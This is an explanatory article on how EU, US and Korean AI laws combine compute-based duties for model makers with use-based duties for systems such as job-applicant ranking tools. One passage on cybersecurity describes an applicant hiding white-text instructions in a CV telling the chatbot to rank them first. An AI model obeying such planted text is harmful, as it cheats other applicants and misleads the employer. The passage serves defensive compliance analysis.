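# When capability-triggered and deployment-triggered AI obligations apply to the same system

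## Two kinds of legal trigger and the companies they bind

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties on companies in two main ways. Some duties apply to a company that trains a very large or very capable AI model, regardless of how the model is later used. Others apply to a company that sells or runs AI for a sensitive task, such as choosing whom to hire, even if the AI itself is small or not very capable. The European Union and South Korea each have both kinds of duty in a single act, while in the United States they are in separate state laws. A hiring product can run on a very large model, so both kinds can apply to the same product, and it is not always clear which company must do what.

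### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe it as a large collection of numeric values, called parameters, which adjust as the model processes its training data. A system is the model together with the interface, instructions, tools and safeguards that make it usable. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022, is a system, and its model at launch was GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models also run inside Microsoft's Copilot, as Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, so systems from different companies can share a model. Heim and Koessler count the parameters and source code as the model and everything else as the system, but they add that no common distinction exists and that regulators need to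 supply one.

A capability-triggered duty applies to a model or its maker because of the model's training compute or measured capability. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), for example, requires a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A deployment-triggered duty applies to a system because of its use or setting. The same act requires a company that sells software for screening job applicants to check it against the legal requirements (a conformity assessment) before sale.

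The companies have different names in different laws. In EU law, a provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. US and Korean statutes usually use the term "developer" instead, and its definition varies by law. An integrator builds a system on someone else's model, which makes it the provider of that system in the EU. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a software firm that builds another firm's model into a tool for screening job candidates. A deployer, such as an employer, uses the finished system in its own work. One company can hold several of these roles.

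### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at that rate. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore require about 53,000 such chips running at full speed for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks. A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design, since it grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data.

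That second method is a large part of the appeal because it gives an answer before training begins, when the developer has already budgeted for the chips but nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Heim and Koessler add that the figure takes little effort to calculate, that a cloud company could help verify it without seeing the model's design, and that a developer who cuts compute to escape a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Training costs also rise with compute. They estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, at 2024 prices and excluding staff, so a threshold in that range leaves out most small firms.

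Compute is linked to risk only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, both because people can misuse the model for worse things and because more people come to rely on it. Each link is a loose correlation, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

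Developers can also count operations more easily than anyone else can. In a list that runs to mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at or above 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. Where developers had disclosed too little, it inferred compute from test scores. When the group tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, which is too imprecise to establish whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

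Sources also disagree about what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the first and largest training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only around 1%. A recital of the EU act also includes later training and the generation of synthetic data. The EU's choice has probably held up better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, has grown in relative importance, as has the compute a model uses while answering. Compute used while answering normally falls outside a training total, however that total is defined.

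This contributes to the main objection, that a compute threshold measures the resources used to build a model and misses much of what makes it dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that compute takes no account of how models spread through the economy. Meyers and colleagues stress distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to teach a small one and gets comparable results with a fraction of the compute. The small model can then stay below the threshold while keeping much of the large model's ability.

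Defenders reply that the threshold only has to pick out models for a closer look, and that evaluations can then decide what precautions a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly concludes that compute works best as a first screen that takes little effort. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reaches much the same view. It accepts that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened but still rates compute the best proxy available before release. (Lennart Heim is an author of both this study and the 2024 paper, so their views are not wholly independent.) Under the EU act, the Commission can partly correct for misses by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Exempting a model above the threshold is harder. Its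 provider can argue that it lacks the relevant capabilities, but Meyers and colleagues observe that the act expects such arguments to succeed only "exceptionally". The first screen therefore already creates a good deal of work for a company just over the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The Commission can and must update it when technology requires, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that it had not committed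 to doing so. A companion study for the Joint Research Centre proposes identifying the most capable models from their scores on a range of tests. These scores are closer than compute to what the law is meant to capture, but they require a trained model.

### Context of use as a trigger

The case for looking at use is simpler. The same model can suggest a dinner menu and rank job applicants, but a mistake can lose someone a job only in the second case. How bad the mistake is depends on who the applicants are and whether a person checks the ranking. The compute behind the model is a very poor measure of this. An old, cheap model that marks down qualified candidates because of their sex wrongs them just as much as a new, expensive one. Heim and Koessler fully concede that bias in hiring, education and public services needs rules on applications, and that the type of application should be decisive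 for those rules.

A law that sorts products by intended purpose, meaning the use a provider specifies in its instructions and marketing, works well for a product with one purpose but badly for a general-purpose model, which can do thousands of things its maker never listed. A flaw in the model can also appear in every product built on it, and the companies selling those products may have no way to find it, let alone fix it.

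Meyers and colleagues describe how a use-based law could have worked. Because a model does nothing until someone builds it into a system, the law could have held the system's provider responsible wherever the model came from, and classified a multi-purpose system separately for each use. (Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer, supported the project; the authors state that the views are their own.) The approach is coherent, and it may be enough for a hiring tool if the integrator can get the information it needs from the model's maker. It is less convincing for a general chatbot that helps someone break into computer networks, since that is not its intended purpose.

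Both triggers can miss risks that become systemic because many people use a model, whatever its capability. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* deals with these risks, which include bias. Suppose hundreds of employers screen applicants with tools built on one mid-sized model. Each tool might look tolerable by itself, and the model might fall below every compute threshold, but an applicant whom the model undervalues would get the same judgement from every one of these employers.

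### How both came to sit in one EU act

The Commission's 2021 proposal based obligations on use alone. It regulated AI systems, and its drafters assumed that each system would have a particular purpose and a provider in charge of all its parts. The proposal sorted systems into four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems that needed checks before sale, systems subject to transparency requirements, and everything else. High-risk systems were largely those intended for a listed sensitive use or for a safety role in a regulated product.

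ChatGPT arrived while the negotiations were under way. It had no single purpose, and the model inside it could also power another company's product. Meyers and colleagues describe the dispute that followed. Companies building systems argued that they could not answer for risks inside a model they had not made, while model makers said they could not be responsible for risks that appeared only in someone else's product. Lawmakers were reluctant to pass a law that let each side blame the other. Two other concerns were that some risks came from the models themselves and that one model might face conflicting sets of rules, depending on its uses.

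The negotiators responded by keeping the rules on systems and adding a second set for general-purpose models. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The two reached an informal deal in December 2023, and the act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

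The second set has two levels. Under Commission guidelines, training compute above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, images or video together indicate that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, the act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which makes it a systemic-risk model with heavier duties. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems. A company subject to both sets of rules may therefore have two regulators.

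### Four possible results

Double coverage means that two duties with different origins apply to the same system, whether or not they require the same work. In the best cases, the duties complement each other. For example, a model's maker tests whether the model could help an attacker write malicious code, the maker of a hiring tool tests whether the tool's rankings disadvantage women, and neither test could replace the other.

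Duplication occurs when companies have to do the same work twice, or when one company has to report the same facts in two formats to two authorities. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports complaints of this kind from 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The sample is small, and many of the complaints concern the AI Act's overlap with other EU laws, so they are weak evidence about overlap between the Act's rules on models and its rules on systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is also weak evidence, because this amending law addresses overlap with product-safety law, letting the Commission limit some AI Act requirements where that law already gives equivalent protection.

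A gap exists when a harm occurs and no company had a duty to prevent or report it, or the duty fell on a company unable to carry it out. Interviewees told Hacker and colleagues that responsibilities were unclear between model makers and the firms that build on their models. Meyers and colleagues give an example from the EU act. If a system outside the high-risk list contributes to a death, and its model is below the systemic-risk line, only the system's provider has a duty to report, although the model's maker may be the only company able to find the cause.

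A conflict, which is rarer and harder to identify, exists when a company cannot fully meet one duty without falling short on another. For example, an integrator might need details of a model's weaknesses to test its hiring tool, while the model's maker has a duty to keep those details from attackers. If a confidentiality agreement lets the maker share the details and still meet that duty, the duties cause friction but do not conflict.

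### A tool that ranks job applicants

Recruitment is a good test case because it is an ordinary business use, and the EU already lists software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. The tool in this example reads each application, compares it with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The employer uses it the same way throughout, and only how it is supplied changes.

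| Arrangement | Who makes the model | How the model reaches the tool | Who makes the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI company | It never leaves the company | The same AI company |
| 2 | An AI company | The tool sends requests to it over the internet | An integrator |
| 3 | An AI company that publishes the weights (the model's parameters) | The integrator downloads the weights and fine-tunes them | An integrator |

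In arrangement 1, one company knows both how the model was trained and what the tool is for, and it has no supplier to blame if something goes wrong.

Arrangement 2 splits that knowledge between the integrator and the model's maker. The integrator decides what the tool sends to the model and how the tool uses the answers, but it cannot look inside the model, and the maker can change the model from one week to the next. The maker may know little about the jobs or the applicants.

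In arrangement 3, the integrator gets its own copy of the model. It can train the copy further, for example on past hiring decisions, which may make the rankings more useful but may also teach the model earlier recruiters' prejudices. The original maker cannot withdraw the copy and may never learn that the hiring tool exists.

The employer has the least technical knowledge of anyone in the chain, but it chooses which vacancies to use the tool for and decides whether a recruiter reads the applications at the bottom of the list.

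## European Union: one company makes both the model and the system

Suppose an AI company trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, builds a general chatbot on it and sells subscriptions to employers. A recruiter at one employer uploads 200 applications and a job description, and asks the chatbot to rank the applicants. The company is the provider of both the model and the system, and the employer is the deployer. According to a recital of the AI Act, such a provider must meet the rules for both models and systems.

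### The duties and their dates

The company's duties for the model come from Articles 51 to 55. If the chatbot is high-risk, Articles 8 to 17 add duties for the system.

| Rules on | Articles | What the company must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 51, 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will | 2 August 2025 |
| The model | 53 | Keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
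| The model | 54 | Appoint a representative in the EU if the company is based elsewhere | 2 August 2025 |
| The model | 55 | Evaluate the model, including through simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware | 2 August 2025 |
| The system | 8, 9 | Meet the requirements in light of the intended purpose, and manage risks throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 |
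| The system | 10 | Check training and test data for quality and bias | 2 December 2027 |
| The system | 11, 12 | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |
| The system | 13, 14 | Give employers instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee it | 2 December 2027 |
| The system | 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |
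| The system | 16, 17 | Complete the conformity assessment, register the system, and run a quality management system | 2 December 2027 |

Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not fine model makers until 2 August 2026. For a recruitment system, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the product before sale.

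For 28 months, the company has duties for its model but none of the high-risk duties for its chatbot. Under the original act, the gap would have lasted 12 months, because the recruitment rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

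The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management. Late standards are a fair reason to give a small software firm more time, but a weaker one for the maker of a systemic-risk model, which has had to evaluate that model since 2025 without any standards. The Commission has not yet requested standards for models and instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply. Following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

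Much of the omnibus has little to do with this case. It lets smaller firms file simpler documentation, narrows the definition of a safety component, and bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It also softens the duty to train staff in AI, so providers and deployers must now support their staff's learning but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Apart from the delay, the omnibus affects the chatbot's maker most by changing who supervises it.

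Some rules on systems already apply during the 28 months. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the practices banned since February 2025. The transparency rules in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). The transparency rules do little for a job applicant. Their main requirement for chatbots is that people know they are dealing with an AI, but the recruiter already knows this and the applicant never talks to the chatbot. Data-protection and discrimination law apply throughout, but in hiring they mostly bind the employer.

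The omnibus also allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This permission already covers models and systems that are not high-risk, but it explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in them. The company may therefore use such data to test whether its chatbot treats applicants fairly, but the high-risk rules do not require this test until December 2027.

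A chatbot already on sale on 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Companies revise their chatbots often, so most chatbots will probably lose this exemption soon. But it gives a company some reason to release a hiring feature in November 2027 and then avoid changing it. If the system is for use by public authorities, the provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

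### When a general chatbot counts as high-risk

A tool that a company sells for ranking applicants is clearly high-risk. The act makes exceptions for some listed uses, such as narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work for a human assessment, but not for systems that profile people. Ranking applicants involves profiling, since it evaluates people's suitability for work from their personal data. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), software that removes duplicate applications or puts CVs into a standard format can stay outside the high-risk category, while software that filters, scores or ranks candidates will typically fall inside it. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the work among several tools if together they shape the outcome. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, similarly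 reads the Commission's draft guidelines as treating the analysis and filtering of applications as a single high-risk continuum.

A general chatbot is harder to classify because the classification depends on its intended purpose, and the provider may never have mentioned recruitment. The provider sets that purpose through its instructions, marketing, technical documentation and other statements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the act with the changes marked, shows that lawmakers did not change the definition of intended purpose.

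Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) applies that definition to general-purpose products. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This holds especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The provider must describe any limits clearly and concretely in all its materials.

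Whether the recruiter's chatbot is high-risk therefore depends largely on how the company describes it. If the company's website shows a recruiter ranking applications, the chatbot is high-risk on any reading. It is also high-risk under paragraph 12 if the company sells it as an assistant for every task at work without mentioning recruitment. Banning applicant ranking in the terms of service would not help if the sales team still pitched the chatbot to personnel departments. The company avoids the high-risk rules only if its instructions, contracts, marketing and technical documents all exclude this use. Paragraph 12 does not expressly require the chatbot to refuse when a recruiter uploads applications anyway, although a refusal would make the exclusion more credible.

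DLA Piper argues the opposite, that the user decides what to do with a multi-purpose system and therefore sets its intended purpose. On this view, an employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties under Article 25, which governs how responsibility moves along the supply chain.

This is a weak reading of the definition, because the definition refers to the provider's intention, but the structure of the act gives it more support. Article 25 makes someone a provider if they change the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. This implies that such a system can begin outside the high-risk category. If nearly every general chatbot were high-risk from launch, the rule would rarely apply.

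Paragraph 12 also makes awkward use of foreseeability. The act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, and the draft guidelines repeat this distinction in paragraph 10. Yet paragraph 12 uses foreseeability partly to decide what the intended purpose is. The Commission can answer that a company that advertises a product for everything has chosen to include the foreseeable uses. This is convincing when the company markets the product to personnel departments, but less so when it just doesn't mention them.

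DLA Piper accepts that paragraph 12 effectively presumes broadly marketed systems to be high-risk, and that this presumption may be hard to rebut. A cautious company might respond by excluding recruitment uses everywhere, which costs much less than a conformity assessment. An employer that then used the system to rank applicants anyway could take on the provider's duties without access to the training data or the model's test results. Paragraph 12 appears intended to keep responsibility with the maker, but it could in this way shift that responsibility to the party least able to carry it.

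The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its AI Act help site, describes the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Companies therefore have a year to prepare for the recruitment rules without a settled answer on whether those rules cover general chatbots.

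### How far the same work satisfies both sets of duties

If the chatbot is high-risk, its maker has several pairs of duties with similar names. A company in both roles can more easily share work between the duties in a pair, but some pairs overlap more than others.

The company's two risk assessments share little work because they cover different risks. Article 55 requires it to assess systemic risks, which the act defines as risks that are specific to the most capable models, can significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. The code of practice names four that its signatories must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose or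 misuse it in foreseeable ways.

The two assessments overlap most on discrimination. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and a recital mentions that models can cause harmful bias, so a company could reasonably test its model for bias under Article 55. It would still need another test for Article 9, because a model can look fair on average across jobs and still be unfair in each one.

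Suppose the company tests ten occupations. In five of them, equally qualified men are 10 percentage points more likely than women to reach the shortlist, and in the other five women have the same advantage. The average difference is zero, even though the ranking is biased in every occupation. The ranking can also change with the recruiter's wording or the order of the 200 applications, and a test of the model alone might not cover either. The company needs separate assessments of the model and the system, though it can reuse test data and staff.

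Article 9 lets a provider combine its risk management with procedures that other EU law requires. The omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do this where the AI Act overlaps with product-safety law. It does not require guidelines on the overlap between the act's rules on models and its rules on systems, so the company will have to decide for itself how much to merge.

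**Technical documentation.** The company can reuse much more of its work here. The file on the model must describe its architecture, training process, data, computing resources and evaluations. The file on the system must also explain how the company developed the system and what data it used, so the company can use much of its description of the model in both files.

The system's file must also state the system's intended purpose in hiring, explain how a recruiter can oversee the ranking, report accuracy for the groups of people on whom employers will use the system, and include a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The company cannot derive any of this from the model's parameter count. It can sensibly treat the model's file as one chapter of the system's file if it updates both when the model changes.

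**Cybersecurity.** Article 55 requires the company to protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Theft is an important risk because someone who copies the model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour or results. In recruitment, an applicant may hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the chatbot to rank their application first. Securing the data centre does not prevent this, because the recruiter uploads the instruction along with the application.

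Some measures serve both duties. For example, controls on who can alter the model protect it from sabotage and also protect every ranking it produces. But the company also needs to test the finished chatbot with hostile applications, which it would have no reason to do if it were worried only about theft.

The omnibus adds a rule that a high-risk system automatically satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. The rule does not extend to the model's obligations under Article 55. It may also not apply to a chatbot that employers reach only through a website, since the Cyber Resilience Act covers products but not every online service. Most of that law applies only from 11 December 2027, nine days after the recruitment rules begin.

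**Responsibility inside the company.** These obligations are probably the easiest pair to combine. Article 17 requires a quality management system that includes a clear division of responsibilities among managers and other staff. The code of practice has a similar commitment for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret that commitment, identifies four responsibilities that a signatory must allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company could use the same structure for the hiring product, but it would need to name different people for some of the work, because an expert on biological weapons may not be suited to take responsibility for bias in shortlists.

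Other duties have no close counterpart. The copyright policy and public summary of training data concern only the model, and automatic logs and instructions for employers concern only the system. Article 53 also requires the company to give information to other firms that build on its model, but there is no other firm to inform when the company builds its own chatbot.

### Who supervises the company and the employer

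The company has one main regulator, the AI Office, for both sets of duties. Under the original act, the AI Office could already monitor a system when the same provider had developed the model. The omnibus makes this power exclusive. Amended Article 75(1)(a) covers systems based on general-purpose models where the same provider, or providers within the same undertaking, developed both. An undertaking can include several companies in one corporate group, so the AI company could not change its regulator by having a subsidiary develop the chatbot. (Systems inside very large online platforms come under the AI Office by a separate rule.)

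National authorities keep control of some systems even when one company made everything:

- systems related to products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in the act
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- systems for the administration of justice
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, where Article 74(6) covers them

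Recruitment is not on this list. The AI Office would probably supervise a hiring tool even if a bank had built it on its own model, because the exception for banks covers systems directly connected with their financial services.

The employer normally remains under its national market surveillance authority. The AI Office supervises a deployer only when the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. If the AI company used the chatbot to hire its own engineers, the AI Office would supervise it as both provider and deployer.

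The employer's duties also begin on 2 December 2027. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the chatbot, keep the logs it controls and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. An ordinary private employer does not have to do this assessment for recruitment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

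This division could slow down a complaint. A rejected applicant might suspect that the ranking penalises career breaks. The national authority can examine whether the recruiter read the lower-ranked applications and followed the instructions. If the fault seems to lie in the chatbot, the authority must ask the AI Office to investigate the company, giving its reasons and describing the facts. The AI Office then has up to four months to announce whether it will act. National equality bodies can obtain documents through the relevant market surveillance authority, but the amended text does not specify how this works when the AI Office is responsible for the provider.

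The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and order the company to give access to the system. It can also make the company's promises of improvement legally binding. Before it restricts or withdraws a product, it must notify the national authority for the market concerned. It receives the company's reports of serious incidents for both the model and the system, though the two reporting duties remain separate.

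Giving the AI Office both jobs is probably sensible here. The staff who examine the model's evaluations can also check whether a bias in the rankings came from the model, and the company does not have to explain its model to 27 national authorities. It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff. The omnibus provides for "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups warned that the most demanding duties for advanced models rely on companies' own declarations, and called for more capacity to verify them. The conformity assessment of a recruitment system is also a self-assessment, so the AI Office will need to check the company's work under both sets of rules.

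### Fines

The maximum fines for breaking the main duties are the same for the model and the system, but those for giving the regulator false information differ.

| Breach | Who imposes the fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The company's duties for the model | Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| The company's high-risk duties for the system | AI Office | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
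| Incorrect information about the model in reply to a formal request | Commission | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Incorrect information about the system | AI Office | 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher |
| The employer's duties | National authority | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the first four rows all refer to the same institution. For small and mid-sized firms, the maximum fine for breaking the rules on systems is the lower of the two figures.

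The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million for breaching the model duties and another €300 million for breaching the system duties. The act sets no combined ceiling. A company that failed to assess systemic risks and also failed to test its rankings for bias could be fined separately for each failure. If both cases rested on the same conduct, such as one neglected security flaw, the company could argue that two fines would be disproportionate or would punish it twice.

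In system cases, the omnibus also lets the AI Office impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses an inspection, withholds information it has been formally ordered to provide, or ignores an order to correct its product. For the company with €10 billion in turnover, this comes to about €1.4 million a day. Article 101, which governs fines for model makers, sets no daily rate. A company could therefore owe more for each day it resisted an order to fix its hiring chatbot, but if it resisted an order about the underlying model, it would risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover, without daily payments.

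## European Union: a recruitment tool built on another company's model

In arrangement 2, an AI company makes the model and an integrator makes the recruitment tool, which sends its requests to the model over the internet. The AI company has the duties for the model, and from 2 December 2027 the integrator has the high-risk duties for the tool. But some of what the integrator must prove depends on how the AI company built and tested the model. So whether the EU rules work here depends largely on what the AI company must tell the integrator.

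### How the integrator becomes the provider

A company licenses a general chat system and writes software that sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt. The chat system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate's place. The company has not retrained the model or altered the chat system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels-based Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a product much like this one.

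It still becomes the provider of a high-risk system, under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act. The rule works in four steps:

1. A supplier has put an AI system on the market that is not high-risk. General-purpose systems count.
2. Another party, such as an integrator or an employer, changes the system's intended purpose.
3. The new purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, which includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates.
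4. That party becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

At step 2, the integrator changes the system's purpose by writing a prompt for ranking applicants and selling the result to personnel departments; no technical change is necessary. The supplier then stops being the provider of that system, but it remains the provider of the general chat system it sells to everyone else. The model's maker keeps all its duties for the model. An employer that built the same tool only for its own vacancies would also become a provider, because the act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

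Many integrators buy access to a bare model, without a chat system around it. Because there is no existing system whose purpose could change, the integrator is the provider of a system it developed itself. Its duties are the same, but it probably loses one of its claims to information, because Article 25(2) applies only to suppliers of systems. The boundary between a model and a system can be unclear, since an online service that adds safety filters and other functions to a model may already be a system.

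### What the integrator has to prove

The integrator carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it has to collect the evidence and take responsibility for it. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, goes through several of the high-risk requirements and proposes what suppliers might share for each. For the recruitment tool, the split looks roughly like this:

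| Requirement | What the integrator can do alone | What it needs from the model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Work out how the tool could harm applicants, and test for it | The risks the maker has found, what it did about them and how widely it tested |
| Data (Article 10) | Check the applications it uses in its own tests | The content of the training data, known gaps in it and the results of any bias tests |
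| Logs (Article 12) | Record each request and each ranking | Logs on the maker's servers |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Measure the finished tool's rankings | What makes the model perform worse, its known vulnerabilities, and updates |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect complaints and results from employers | Faults that have appeared in other products built on the model |

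The integrator can learn a lot about the tool without the maker's help. Suppose it submits 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant in each pair took a two-year career break. If the tool ranks the applicant without the break higher in 700 pairs, the integrator knows there is a problem, but not whether the cause is the training data, the maker's later adjustments to the model or the integrator's own prompt. The integrator can rewrite the prompt and test again, but if the result stays the same, only the maker can investigate further.

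Testing also finds only the faults that someone thought to test for. The maker may have learned from another customer that the model misreads qualifications in translated CVs. An integrator that tested only CVs written in English would miss this.

The training data requirement is the most awkward to apply. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the training, validation and test data of systems that use techniques involving the training of models. For other systems, the criteria apply only to test data. An integrator that trains no model itself can argue that its tool belongs in the second group, but the tool is built on a trained model. If the criteria for all three kinds of data apply, the integrator has to vouch for data it has never seen and could not realistically check.

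### Three ways to get the missing information

Article 53(1)(b) requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build systems on it. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and cannot do, and comply with their own duties. It must cover, among other things, acceptable uses, the model's architecture, the format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The maker may protect its trade secrets.

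This is the only one of the three ways already open to the integrator, having applied since August 2025. Its weakness is that it is general, so a company that ranks job applicants gets the same minimum documentation as one that suggests recipes. Schnurr calls the documentation template in the EU's code of practice a natural starting point, but accepts that high-risk systems may need more.

**Cooperation.** Article 25(2) applies to the supplier of a system that someone else has turned into a high-risk one. The original act already required this supplier to cooperate closely, provide the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. The European Parliament and Council made this more specific in the 2026 omnibus. Where relevant, the supplier must now provide:

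- technical documentation good enough to assess whether the new provider meets its duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This list comes close to what the integrator lacks, but the word "known" limits it. A supplier that has never tested its system on job applications has no known hiring failures to disclose, and Article 25(2) does not expressly require it to look for them. The supplier may also not know that it has any duty. Schnurr points out that the act does not seem to require the integrator to tell the supplier about the new purpose, and a supplier with thousands of customers can hardly monitor what each of them builds. In practice, cooperation will probably begin when the integrator asks for it.

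Article 25(4) requires the integrator and anyone who supplies a part of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. This must be enough for the integrator to comply fully. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

The omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might supply. This probably clarifies the duty more than it extends it. The original text already exempted open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models", and that exception would make little sense if the duty didn't cover models. But a model's maker can no longer argue that models fall outside the duty.

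The omnibus also added these duties, in Article 25(2) and (4), to the act's list of duties that carry fines, which had previously omitted Article 25. A supplier that refuses to help now risks the same maximum fine as a company that breaches the main high-risk duties. In March 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials to extend the duty to cooperate to model makers and penalise breaches. No recital of the final law explains the changes to Article 25.

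Article 25 does not apply to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027. An integrator that wants to finish its conformity assessment by then has to negotiate with its supplier during 2027, while the supplier still has no duty under Article 25 to agree to anything.

After that date, a model maker that withholds basic facts about its training data may breach both Article 53(1)(b), which applies because the model is general-purpose, and Article 25(4), which applies because the tool ranks job applicants. The AI Office enforces Article 53(1)(b), the model documentation rule. National authorities seem to enforce Article 25(4) here, because different companies made the model and the tool. If the tool is part of a very large online platform or search engine, however, the AI Office supervises it instead. Otherwise, the integrator might have to complain to both the AI Office and a national authority.

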